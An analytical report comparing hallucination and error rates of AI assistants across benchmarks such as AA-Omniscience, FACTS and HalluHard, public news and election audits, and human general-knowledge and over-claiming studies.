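When AA-Omniscience first appeared, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. By 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The questions in the second edition are harder for most models, so easier questions cannot explain this improvement.

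Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and the wrong-when-not-right rate, from which it is easy to calculate the error share:

error share = (100% − accuracy) × wrong-when-not-right rate

Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68.4% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 70.0% of the remaining 31.6% (its wrong-when-not-right rate), which is 22.1% of all questions. The table applies the same calculation to other models. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon are less exact because they come from its net score and its wrong-when-not-right rate of 11%.

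| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong-when-not-right rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **November 2025, first edition** | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| **November 2026, version 1.1** | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 22.1% | 9.5% | 70.0% |
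| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6% | 19.1% | 19.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3% | 2.2% | 49.5% | 4.3% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the board, but it gave more wrong answers than any of the other three 2026 models in the table. Gemini 4 Argon answered far fewer questions correctly but gave only a tenth as many wrong answers. A model can therefore have the highest accuracy and still give the most wrong answers if it rarely declines questions it can't answer.

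Fable 5.1 and Argon have almost identical net scores of about 46 when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. Per 100 of these questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 20 more right answers than Argon and about 20 more wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer is tripled, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Argon scores about 42 and Fable 5.1 only 2. If the penalty is halved instead, Fable 5.1 scores 57 and Argon 47. Someone who plans to check every answer might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but Argon is the better choice for someone who intends to copy the answers straight into a report.

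Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model in 2025, and its error share was about the same as Fable 5.1's a year later. But of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 24% of Fable 5.1's. A user would have been unwise to trust an answer from Haiku, despite its hallucination ranking. The ranking can mislead even more with very small models. In August 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' board was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. It presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer, which was probably most of them.

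Recent updates have had quite different effects on errors. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported first-edition results for Claude Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% with the update, but the wrong-when-not-right rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a result, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. This matched the gain in right answers, so the net score stayed the same.

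OpenAI's update did much better. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 9 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's wrong-when-not-right rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. If Astra's accuracy was then close to its November figure, its error share was about 20%, compared with about 39% for Sol. Most of this reduction must have come from declining more often, because accuracy rose by only 4 points. Evidently a developer can make a model much more willing to decline without it getting fewer questions right.

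Knowledge and caution also seem to depend on different things. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted a strong relationship between accuracy and size among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Size predicts net scores much less well. In the first results, Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less often. The best model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

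Small differences between these scores don't mean much. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the answers and said scores on its overall index had risen slightly. Claude Fable 5's net score on AA-Omniscience was 40 in June and 43 after the change, and the new grader is the most likely reason. Claude Fable 5.1's results also include some answers from Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, because Anthropic's system passes them requests it flags as a safety risk. This affected only about 4% of the text across all the company's main tests. Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra was on the leaderboard at the start of November, so these figures don't cover the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

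### PersonQA and the lack of human scores

PersonQA, an in-house OpenAI test, is more relevant to rare entities because it asks only about people. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report from April 2025, gives o3 an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%. The older o1 had 47% and 16%, and the smaller o4-mini had 36% and 48%. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes both more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern of more correct answers alongside more false ones.

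These scores are too old to describe current assistants. The system card also doesn't break down the results by how well known the people are, so it doesn't show whether errors were more common for obscure people.

None of these four tests has a published score for people answering from memory. The only human figure for SimpleQA, a 94.4% match with the answer key, comes from a worker who could consult sources. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, but they report no scores for experts.

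A person who declined every question in AA-Omniscience would have come fourth among the 36 models in November 2025. To match the score Gemini 4 Carbon got a year later, they would have to answer at least 54% of the questions correctly, and more if they got any wrong. It is hard to imagine anyone doing that from memory on topics ranging from contract law to JavaScript.

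## Answer tools that search the web, in controlled tests and audits

Most commercial assistants can now search the web, so closed-book scores overstate how often their users see false answers. In controlled tests, search removes many of the errors, and it seems to help most with obscure people. But researchers and journalists who audit the public tools often report failures in 30%, 45% or more than 60% of answers. Much of this difference comes from the tasks they set and what they count as a failure, and the rest comes from real weaknesses in how assistants search.

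### The same prompts with and without search

OpenAI tested the same models on the same prompts with search off and on. The prompts were LongFact's questions and FActScore's requests for biographies. The table shows the share of claims that were wrong, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. GPT-5 here is the 2025 version that reasons before it answers, and o3 is an older reasoning model.

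| Prompts | GPT-5, no search | GPT-5, search | o3, no search | o3, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Search removed about three-quarters of the errors in the FActScore biographies, but less than half of those in the LongFact answers. This pattern makes sense if search helps most where a model's memory is weakest, because FActScore deliberately includes many obscure people. However, its averages combine famous and obscure people, so they don't give an error rate for the obscure ones. They also can't be compared with PerplexityAI's 28.5% failure rate in 2023, which counted irrelevant facts as failures.

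Search helps even more on short questions. GPT-4o scored 38.2% on SimpleQA from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search version of GPT-4o reached 90% and that GPT-5 with search reached 95.1%. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so GPT-5 with search was close to the highest possible score.

This is strong evidence that search can find obscure facts when they are on the web. Every SimpleQA question has an answer that someone has found online, and FActScore's subjects all have Wikipedia pages. The answer to a question about a local charity or a minor official may not be online.

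### The closed-book and search parts of FACTS

Google's FACTS suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), has a closed-book part with 2,104 questions and a search part with a different set of 1,884. Every model in the search part uses the same search engine, Brave, so a company with a better search engine of its own gets no advantage.

Each share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the shares of right and declined answers, so it may include a few answers that the grader could not decide on.

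| Model | Closed-book: right | Wrong | Declined | With search: right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 1% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 56% | 14% | 73% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% | 68% | 10% | 23% |

The four models differ by 60 percentage points in closed-book accuracy but only 16 points with search. A model with low closed-book accuracy can therefore still do fairly well with search. Claude 4.5 Opus gave by far the most wrong answers without search, but with search it gave slightly fewer than Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5. Searching more often didn't clearly help. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question and had the highest accuracy, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and got 67% right.

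The table does not measure how much search improved each model, because the closed-book and search parts use different questions. To build the closed-book part, Cheng and colleagues collected questions on subjects that many users had shown interest in, chose the least frequent topics among them, and kept only the questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. The search questions often take several steps to answer. One asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave orphan designation to a drug identified only by its number in a database.

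Cheng and colleagues do give a like-for-like comparison for one group of these questions. Earlier Gemini models answered 30% of them correctly without search and 38% with it. This gain is much smaller than on SimpleQA, probably because the models first had to work out which entity each question was about. For instance, a question about John Lennon's birthplace might refer to him only as Yoko Ono's spouse.

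That group makes up about half of the search part, and Cheng and colleagues built it from questions about tail entities in Wikipedia. Another group is called "Hard Tail" because its facts are hard to find, but the entities are not necessarily rare. For example, one question asks how many solo albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released by then. Cheng and colleagues suggest studying whether rarer entities are harder in both parts, so FACTS does not yet provide an error rate for rare entities with search.

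Google's role in building the test could also affect the ranking. A Gemini model drafted the closed-book answer key, which people then checked, and Gemini models grade the answers. But the researchers kept some of the search questions because Gemini models had failed them. The companies have since replaced all the models in the table.

### HalluHard and unsupported citations

Both of these tests mainly check whether an answer is true, while HalluHard also checks whether the cited source supports it. HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the assistant has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then looks for the source, opens the full text where it can (including PDFs), and checks whether the text contains the claim.

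A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist, if the assistant gets the source's details wrong, or if the source doesn't support the claim. Even a true statement counts if its citation is wrong. By this standard, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, and GPT-5.2's from 53.8% to 38.2%.

On the research questions, Fan, Delsad and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately:

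| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Source does not support the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search eliminated most of the invented references, but the sources still didn't support many of the claims. One reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more papers, so Claude's better result may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read.

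Search didn't help with every subject. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and the share of Claude's programming answers with at least one hallucination rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

Most of HalluHard's questions concern technical subjects rather than rare entities, but a side experiment used 350 short questions, some of which asked about artworks by little-known artists in local galleries or research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording to ask about invented works. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented works, and gave more false answers about the obscure real ones. Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure work leaves some traces in the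 training text, which makes the model more likely to guess. This fits the earlier concern that a model may recognise a name but have little information about it.

### How a search fails on an obscure subject

An assistant can make a mistake at several points between the question and the cited answer. The first is when it chooses whether to search. If a model only partly recognises a name, it may answer from memory when it should have looked the name up.

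In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an audit of answers to voters' questions, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found that only about a third of answers without any citation were complete. Among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were complete. They think the models had probably not searched for these answers, even though search was available.

If the assistant does search, there may be no page with the answer, or the search engine may not find it. The assistant should then say that it found nothing, but it can instead guess or rely on what it learned in training. Benchmarks provide very little evidence of how often this happens, because researchers need a source to write an answer key and so leave out the entities for which search is least useful. FACTS, for example, requires a Wikipedia page for its closed-book questions.

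Even when a suitable page exists, finding it can be the hardest part. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 claims. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found useful pages. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those summaries would largely give away the answer, so the 0.90 shows only that the models could use the right page once they had it, not that they had become good fact-checkers.

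An obscure person may also share a name with someone better known. A search for a village councillor called James Baldwin will mostly return pages about the novelist, and the assistant has to rule these out, which is harder when it has almost no information about the councillor. Irrelevant search results caused few of the errors that Zhao and colleagues examined, so such mix-ups may be uncommon for entities with good web pages, but they could be much more common for people who have none.

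The assistant may also copy a page that is wrong or out of date. Readers can check a page about a famous subject against many others, but an obscure subject may have only one or two. Old versions of local rules also often stay online after the rules change. Minnesota, for example, changed its law in 2024 to let any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot, but in 2026 models often still gave the old rule, that the witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary.

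Publishing a correct page doesn't always stop chatbots from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about those images and claims.

Finally, the assistant can find the right page and still misreport it, as in HalluHard and in many of the errors that Zhao and colleagues examined. A citation can make these errors harder to notice, because a reader who sees a relevant link may assume it supports the sentence.

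### What the public audits tested

Some audits relate to obscure facts much more closely than others. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published one of the best known in March 2025. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They checked by hand whether each response identified the right article, publisher and address.

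The test measured whether the tools could trace an excerpt to its source article. They answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The test is relevant to rare entities because few other pages will discuss any one article, but it doesn't measure how often the tools make false statements about people or places. The researchers chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results, so the failures can't be explained by the articles being impossible to find.

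The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published a much larger audit in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in about 31%, and major accuracy problems in about 20%.

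An EBU official called the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual", according to the German broadcaster DW. That may be true of news, but the audit gives little information about rare entities because its main questions concerned prominent stories. For example, some assistants named Francis as the current pope after his death. The pope is very well known, so errors like this come from out-of-date information rather than obscurity.

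Full Fact's benchmark, published in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is more relevant to local facts. Fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

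Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation around the more sensitive subjects. But several models presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, and some gave outdated figures as current. The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it is better for showing how answers change from day to day than for estimating an overall error rate. The rules it covers are important national policies with plenty of official documentation.

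The audit of election answers by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an organisation that studies disinformation, is the most useful of the four for local facts. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 misleading ones for each of ten US states. They put each question to six models once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. They used official sources to prepare full answers to the ordinary questions. A language model then flagged possible problems, and seven analysts graded the responses.

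In English, 71% of the ordinary answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% got the main point right but left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. The share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 89% for GPT-5.5 to 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. In Spanish, 55% of answers overall were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate.

The results by state help distinguish a lack of good information from a failure to use it. In Arizona, even GPT-5.5 scored only 70%, and the gap between the best and worst models was 23 points. Five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for fixing a ballot whose signature officials could not verify. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that current information was hard for any of the models to find. In North Carolina, scores ranged from 27% to 87%, so the information must have been available, and some models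 used it much better than others.

Models also tended to omit details that a question didn't ask for directly, so a test made up of direct questions would miss most of these omissions. In Utah, voters should write a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without one if they verify the signature. When asked about this rule directly, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Across three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and 4 of those explained the signature check.

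The ISD figures don't measure error rates for obscure facts in general. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, which should make errors more common. But elections receive far more attention from officials and journalists than most local matters, and they warn that their results may not extend to less visible civic processes. For example, an assistant could easily do worse on a town's parking rules than on its state's voting rules.

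### Why the rates are so different

The table puts the main results side by side. The figures for GPT-5 on ordinary ChatGPT requests come from a chart by OpenAI.

| Test | Task | What counts as a failure | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 with search | Biographies | A wrong claim | 1.0% of claims |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 with search | ChatGPT users' requests | A wrong claim | 4.5% of claims |
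| OpenAI, GPT-5 with search | ChatGPT users' requests | At least one major wrong claim | 4.8% of answers |
| FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro with search | Multi-step questions | A wrong answer | about 12% of questions |
| ISD, six models, English | Voter questions | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% of answers |
| ISD, six models, English | Voter questions | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% of answers |
| HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with search | Answers with citations | Mainly a citation failure | 30% on average |
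| BBC and EBU, four assistants | News questions | At least one significant issue | 45% of answers |
| Tow Center, eight tools | Finding an article from an excerpt | Wrong identification | over 60% of queries |

With search on for both tasks, GPT-5's share of wrong claims was more than four times as high on users' requests as on biographies. Users presumably ask about recent events, products and personal problems that a benchmark of biographies doesn't cover.

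How serious an error must be to count as a failure matters at least as much. Only 4.8% of GPT-5's answers to ChatGPT requests contained a major wrong claim. With seven or eight claims per answer, nearly 30% of answers would contain at least one error of any severity if errors were independent. The real figure is probably lower because errors tend to cluster.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Forum AI reported that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The 36% is the relevant figure for how often chatbots say false things.

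Retellings often blur this distinction. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) counts every answer with what the BBC and EBU called "significant issues" as an error. Less than half that share had major accuracy problems. The significant issues also included missing sources and lack of context, which can matter a lot in journalism but don't make an answer false.

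Accuracy also depends on the version of the product. ISD tested the default models that each company offers for free, and it reached five of the six through developer interfaces instead of the apps that voters use. Those apps may have extra instructions or safeguards for elections, and paid products may use stronger models. Later versions aren't always more accurate. GPT-5.1 got 62% of the FACTS search questions right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.

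Many of the best-known audit results are also old. The Tow Center's 60% describes tools from early 2025. An earlier BBC study, covered in The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, tested four assistants on 100 news questions in December 2024. Forty-five BBC journalists graded the responses and found significant issues in 51% of the answers. The drop from 51% to 45% in the later study isn't good evidence of progress, because that study used different questions and involved many more broadcasters. Both figures are too old to quote as the error rate of assistants in late 2026.

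The age of the models can't explain all the failures, because the ISD audit tested models from 2026 and still found many. Chance also affects the audit's results, since ISD asked each question only once per model and language, and the same model sometimes got an issue right in one answer and wrong in another. Small differences between models or states in the audit therefore mean little.

### The missing human error rate

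These audits don't report how often people would fail the same tasks, so their error rates can't show that AI is less accurate than people. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, raised this objection about a WIRED article in July 2026.

This is clearly a valid criticism of claims that chatbots are worse than humans. The BBC and EBU's criteria are strict, and a knowledgeable person answering the same questions by phone might often omit context or fail to name a source. Election staff might forget an exception to a complicated rule. It isn't obvious how often the same graders would find a "significant issue" in either's answers.

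In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Without the comparison to search engines, the chatbots' remaining failures might have made them look like a poor choice. The test did not compare chatbots with people, but its results are useful to someone deciding where to look for information.

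The Tow Center's audit allows a rough comparison of this kind, since a Google search could find every article from its excerpt. The comparison is biased because the researchers dropped any excerpt for which Google failed, but it still shows that people had an easy alternative that worked for these articles.

The best reply to Hanson and Sandberg is that many users need an answer they can rely on, however often people get it wrong. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's mistake is harmed even if a neighbour would have made the same mistake. The Open Data Institute, which tested models on questions about British public services, argues that there is "no room for inaccuracies" in answers about subjects such as Capital Gains Tax. At the launch of that research, Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said that trustworthiness should be judged from the point of view of the person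 relying on the information, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

Users also need sources they can check. A neighbour who is unsure about a deadline will often say so, and an official web page usually shows who published it. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models often gave definite answers to questions whose answers were conditional or had recently changed. If the citation is also wrong or missing, the user is unlikely to notice the mistake, which is a defect even if the assistant is right more often than the neighbour.

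This reply justifies publishing absolute error rates, and it is most convincing for failures that could do harm, such as the 12% of ISD's English answers that were outdated or inaccurate. It is less convincing for the BBC and EBU's 45%, which includes many problems that would not mislead anyone about a fact. It also doesn't help a user choose between imperfect sources, because that choice depends on which one is wrong less often.

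The missing comparison with human accuracy on election rules would be fairly easy to make. Researchers could give ISD's 150 ordinary voter questions to people with a browser and a time limit, mix their answers with the models', and have the same analysts grade them all without knowing the source of each answer.

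## People answering from memory

There seem to be no published scores for people answering SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience or PopQA from memory, or for people writing what they remember about the subjects of FActScore's biographies. So nobody seems to have directly compared an assistant without search with a person without notes on rare entities. Researchers have given people and models the same quiz questions, but mostly about better-known subjects. Psychologists have also spent decades measuring what people can recall and how often they give a wrong answer when they could have given none.

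### Quizzes for people and models

By far the largest lead for a model over people is in a Japanese comparison. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) used 3,968 player-written questions from a quiz app. GPT-4o got 95.0% right, while players averaged 41.6%.

The players had a harder task, because the app is a buzzer game in which they can answer before they have seen the whole question. The researchers therefore also gave GPT-4o only the first part of each question. They split the results by whether the answer has an entry in Wikipedia:

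| Who answered | Answer has an article | Answer redirects to another article | No entry | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 41.9% | 41.1% | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o, whole question | 96.6% | 92.2% | 87.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o, first half | 78.1% | 75.5% | 61.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o, first quarter | 47.0% | 42.6% | 26.3% | 44.2% |

GPT-4o did worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while players did almost equally well either way. Given only a quarter of the question, GPT-4o did much worse than the players on answers with no entry. Of these quizzes, this one comes closest to comparing people and models by how rare the answer is.

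This is still a weak test of rarity, because an answer can lack an entry if it is an everyday phrase or if people spell it in several ways. GPT-4o's gap between answers with an article and answers with no entry fell from 27 points to 9 when the researchers accepted alternative spellings. The players' steady 41% also doesn't show that people know obscure things as well as famous ones, because question writers want other players to have a chance and probably give easier clues to obscure answers. Sugiura and colleagues had no information about the players' skill.

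People did better than models on some topics in a small French pilot. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) collected 8,640 French multiple-choice questions, 30 on each of 288 topics, and tested 30 open-weight models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They then gave five French speakers the questions from the models' six best and six worst topics. Judging by the acknowledgements, these speakers appear to have been colleagues at Inria, the French research institute where both researchers work.

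The models beat the people on the first six topics and lost to them on the other six. On those harder topics, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models scored close to 25% at every level, as expected from guessing among four options. Mosolova and Seddah conclude that a model fails at every level of difficulty when a topic is outside its knowledge.

That conclusion may be right, but the study's design partly produces the pattern. The researchers chose the topics by the models' scores, so the models were bound to look strong on one group and weak on the other. A model already near 25% on beginner questions has almost no room to get worse. Across all 288 topics, the models' average accuracy did fall with difficulty, from 60% to 52% to 48%. Five people are too few to establish a human score. The pilot didn't include any closed commercial models, and nobody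 could decline a question. For the models, the researchers took whichever option the model gave the highest probability.

A person may do better than a model on facts that many people remember but reference works rarely mention. All 30 models gave the right diameter for the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant, though millions of people have read that book or seen the film. The models were generally weakest on music, films, celebrities and news.

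American quizbowl gives a more detailed comparison. In quizbowl, each question is a series of clues that start hard and get easier. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, collected more than 300,000 responses from 155 experienced players and about 70 AI systems. They turned the questions into 3,042 items by revealing one more clue at a time, then analysed the responses with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form:

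probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

A player whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose skill is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. Gor and colleagues' version, CAIMIRA, replaces the single skill with five, so a player can be strong on science and weak on history. Each question has its own difficulty and weight for each skill.

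People did better than the models on what the researchers call abductive recall, where the player has to work out what an indirect description refers to. A typical question recounts the plot of a novel without naming anyone in it. The larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, often did better than people on questions full of specific names and events, such as one about a man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a castle in France. Questions about rare entities are more like these, because they usually name the entity and ask for a fact about it, so the results suggest that models have the advantage on them.

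The humans in this comparison were also unusually strong. The players were enthusiasts, and most of the 20 "human agents" in the analysis were groups of 5, 10 or 15 people whose answers the researchers combined by majority vote. The models may have had an advantage too, because the questions had been public since 2011 and the models may have seen some of them in training. For this reason, Gor and colleagues warn against calling the models superhuman.

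*Evaluation of Medium-Large Language Models at Zero-Shot Closed Book Generative Question Answering* (Peinl and Wirth, 2023) reports a score of 70.1% for 87 students and university staff who answered parts of a 110-question test. ChatGPT scored 60.9% and the best open model 71.8%. The human score has little to do with recall, because most of the questions were riddles, word puzzles or common sense, such as whether a pound of silver weighs more than a pound of gold. Only 26% of people noticed that an electric train produces no smoke. All of the participants were also answering in a second language. A few questions needed factual knowledge, and some of the participants, whose median age was 23, didn't know enough about Margaret Thatcher or the hurdler Edwin Moses to answer them.

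### What people recall and what they get wrong

Psychologists have better data on ordinary recall from general-knowledge norms, which are lists of questions with the share of people who answered each one correctly. Nelson and Narens (1980) published the original list in *Norms of 300 General-Information Questions* after testing 270 undergraduates at two American universities. The questions covered history, sport, art, geography, literature and entertainment, and each needed a one-word answer.

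Recall varied widely, even though the subjects were far from obscure. In 1980, 87% of the students could name Tonto, the Lone Ranger's companion, but only 7% knew that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. Tauber, Dunlosky and colleagues repeated the exercise in *General knowledge norms* (2013) and found that few students still knew Tonto. They tested 671 college students, according to The Kent Stater's *KSU professors and students help define the norms of today's knowledge*.

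Many of the students who didn't know an answer gave a wrong one. Discover Magazine's *How USA General Knowledge Has Changed, 1980* lists some of the most common mistakes in the 2013 norms. About 30% put Baghdad in Afghanistan, 21% thought Budapest was the capital of India, 12% placed Mount Everest in the Appalachians, and 11% thought dynamite was named after a Mr Dynamite. When a chatbot gives plausible-sounding false answers like these, people call them hallucinations.

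A German version of the norms has the most useful figures because it separates wrong answers from missing ones. Wertgen and Richter (2023), in *General knowledge norms*, tested 512 people, mostly university students, on a set of 356 questions. Of the 72,277 responses, 37% were right. Almost 36% of the rest were wrong, and the others were blank. These figures imply that about 23% of all responses were wrong and 40% were blank, so about 38% of the answers people gave were wrong.

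When the students didn't give a right answer, they gave a wrong one 36% of the time instead of declining. On AA-Omniscience in November 2026, the same rate was 70% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The questions are completely different, so these figures don't show that the students rank between the two models. But the 36% does show that people often guess when they don't know. On the popular entities in *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4 got 40% of questions right, got 23% wrong and declined 36%, which is very close to the students' results, though those questions were different too.

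The 36% includes tentative guesses as well as confident mistakes. Wertgen and Richter asked people how sure they were of each answer. Their average confidence was 61% in the laboratory and 67% online, close to the 62% of given answers that were right. The students were fairly well calibrated on average, although the researchers note that they were quite confident in some wrong answers. On SimpleQA in 2024, by contrast, models' stated confidence was well above their accuracy.

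Wertgen and Richter report that people's accuracy was 41% online but only 31% in the laboratory, and they don't explain the difference. The online group answered different selections of the questions under different time limits, but some may also have looked up answers, so a closed-book test of people probably needs supervision.

The other result is that a fact can be common knowledge in one country and practically unknown in another. For about 39% of the questions, fewer than 10% of participants answered correctly, and all of these questions came from the American list. Of the 33 questions that at least 90% got right, 20 were new questions about Germany or Europe. Age has a similar effect, so *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* (2021) compares older Americans' recall with that of students in 1980 and 2012.

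All of these norms cover things that someone once considered general knowledge. If fewer than a tenth of students can answer so many of those questions, it is fairly safe to infer that almost nobody picked at random could name the director of a minor film or say when a small Colombian municipality was founded. It is much less clear how many would guess an answer.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

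People can also over-claim, which *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* defines as claiming to know terms that do not exist. The standard test, which Delroy Paulhus and colleagues developed in 2003, asks people how familiar they are with each item in a mix of real and invented names and terms.

Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning found in 2015 that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were more likely to claim knowledge of made-up terms in it. This over-claiming is also more common on subjects that matter to someone's self-image, such as religion, according to *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence*.

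Pollsters have found something similar with fictitious laws. In an American experiment published in 1980, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on the nonexistent "Public Affairs Act". Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. Instructions similarly affect how often models answer. When Epoch AI told models to treat SimpleQA Verified as a guessing game, they almost stopped declining to answer.

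Language models behave similarly, but only up to a point. The models that Giordano and Razniewski tested also made claims about invented subjects when they could have declined. But a person who over-claims usually just ticks a box or says they are in favour of something, which gives nobody a false date or address to act on. GPT-5.4 made nearly 10 claims about each invented subject it wrote about, and DeepSeek V3.2 made about 45. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by asking people who over-claim to write down everything they know about the item. Many would probably then admit that they know nothing, though this is a guess.

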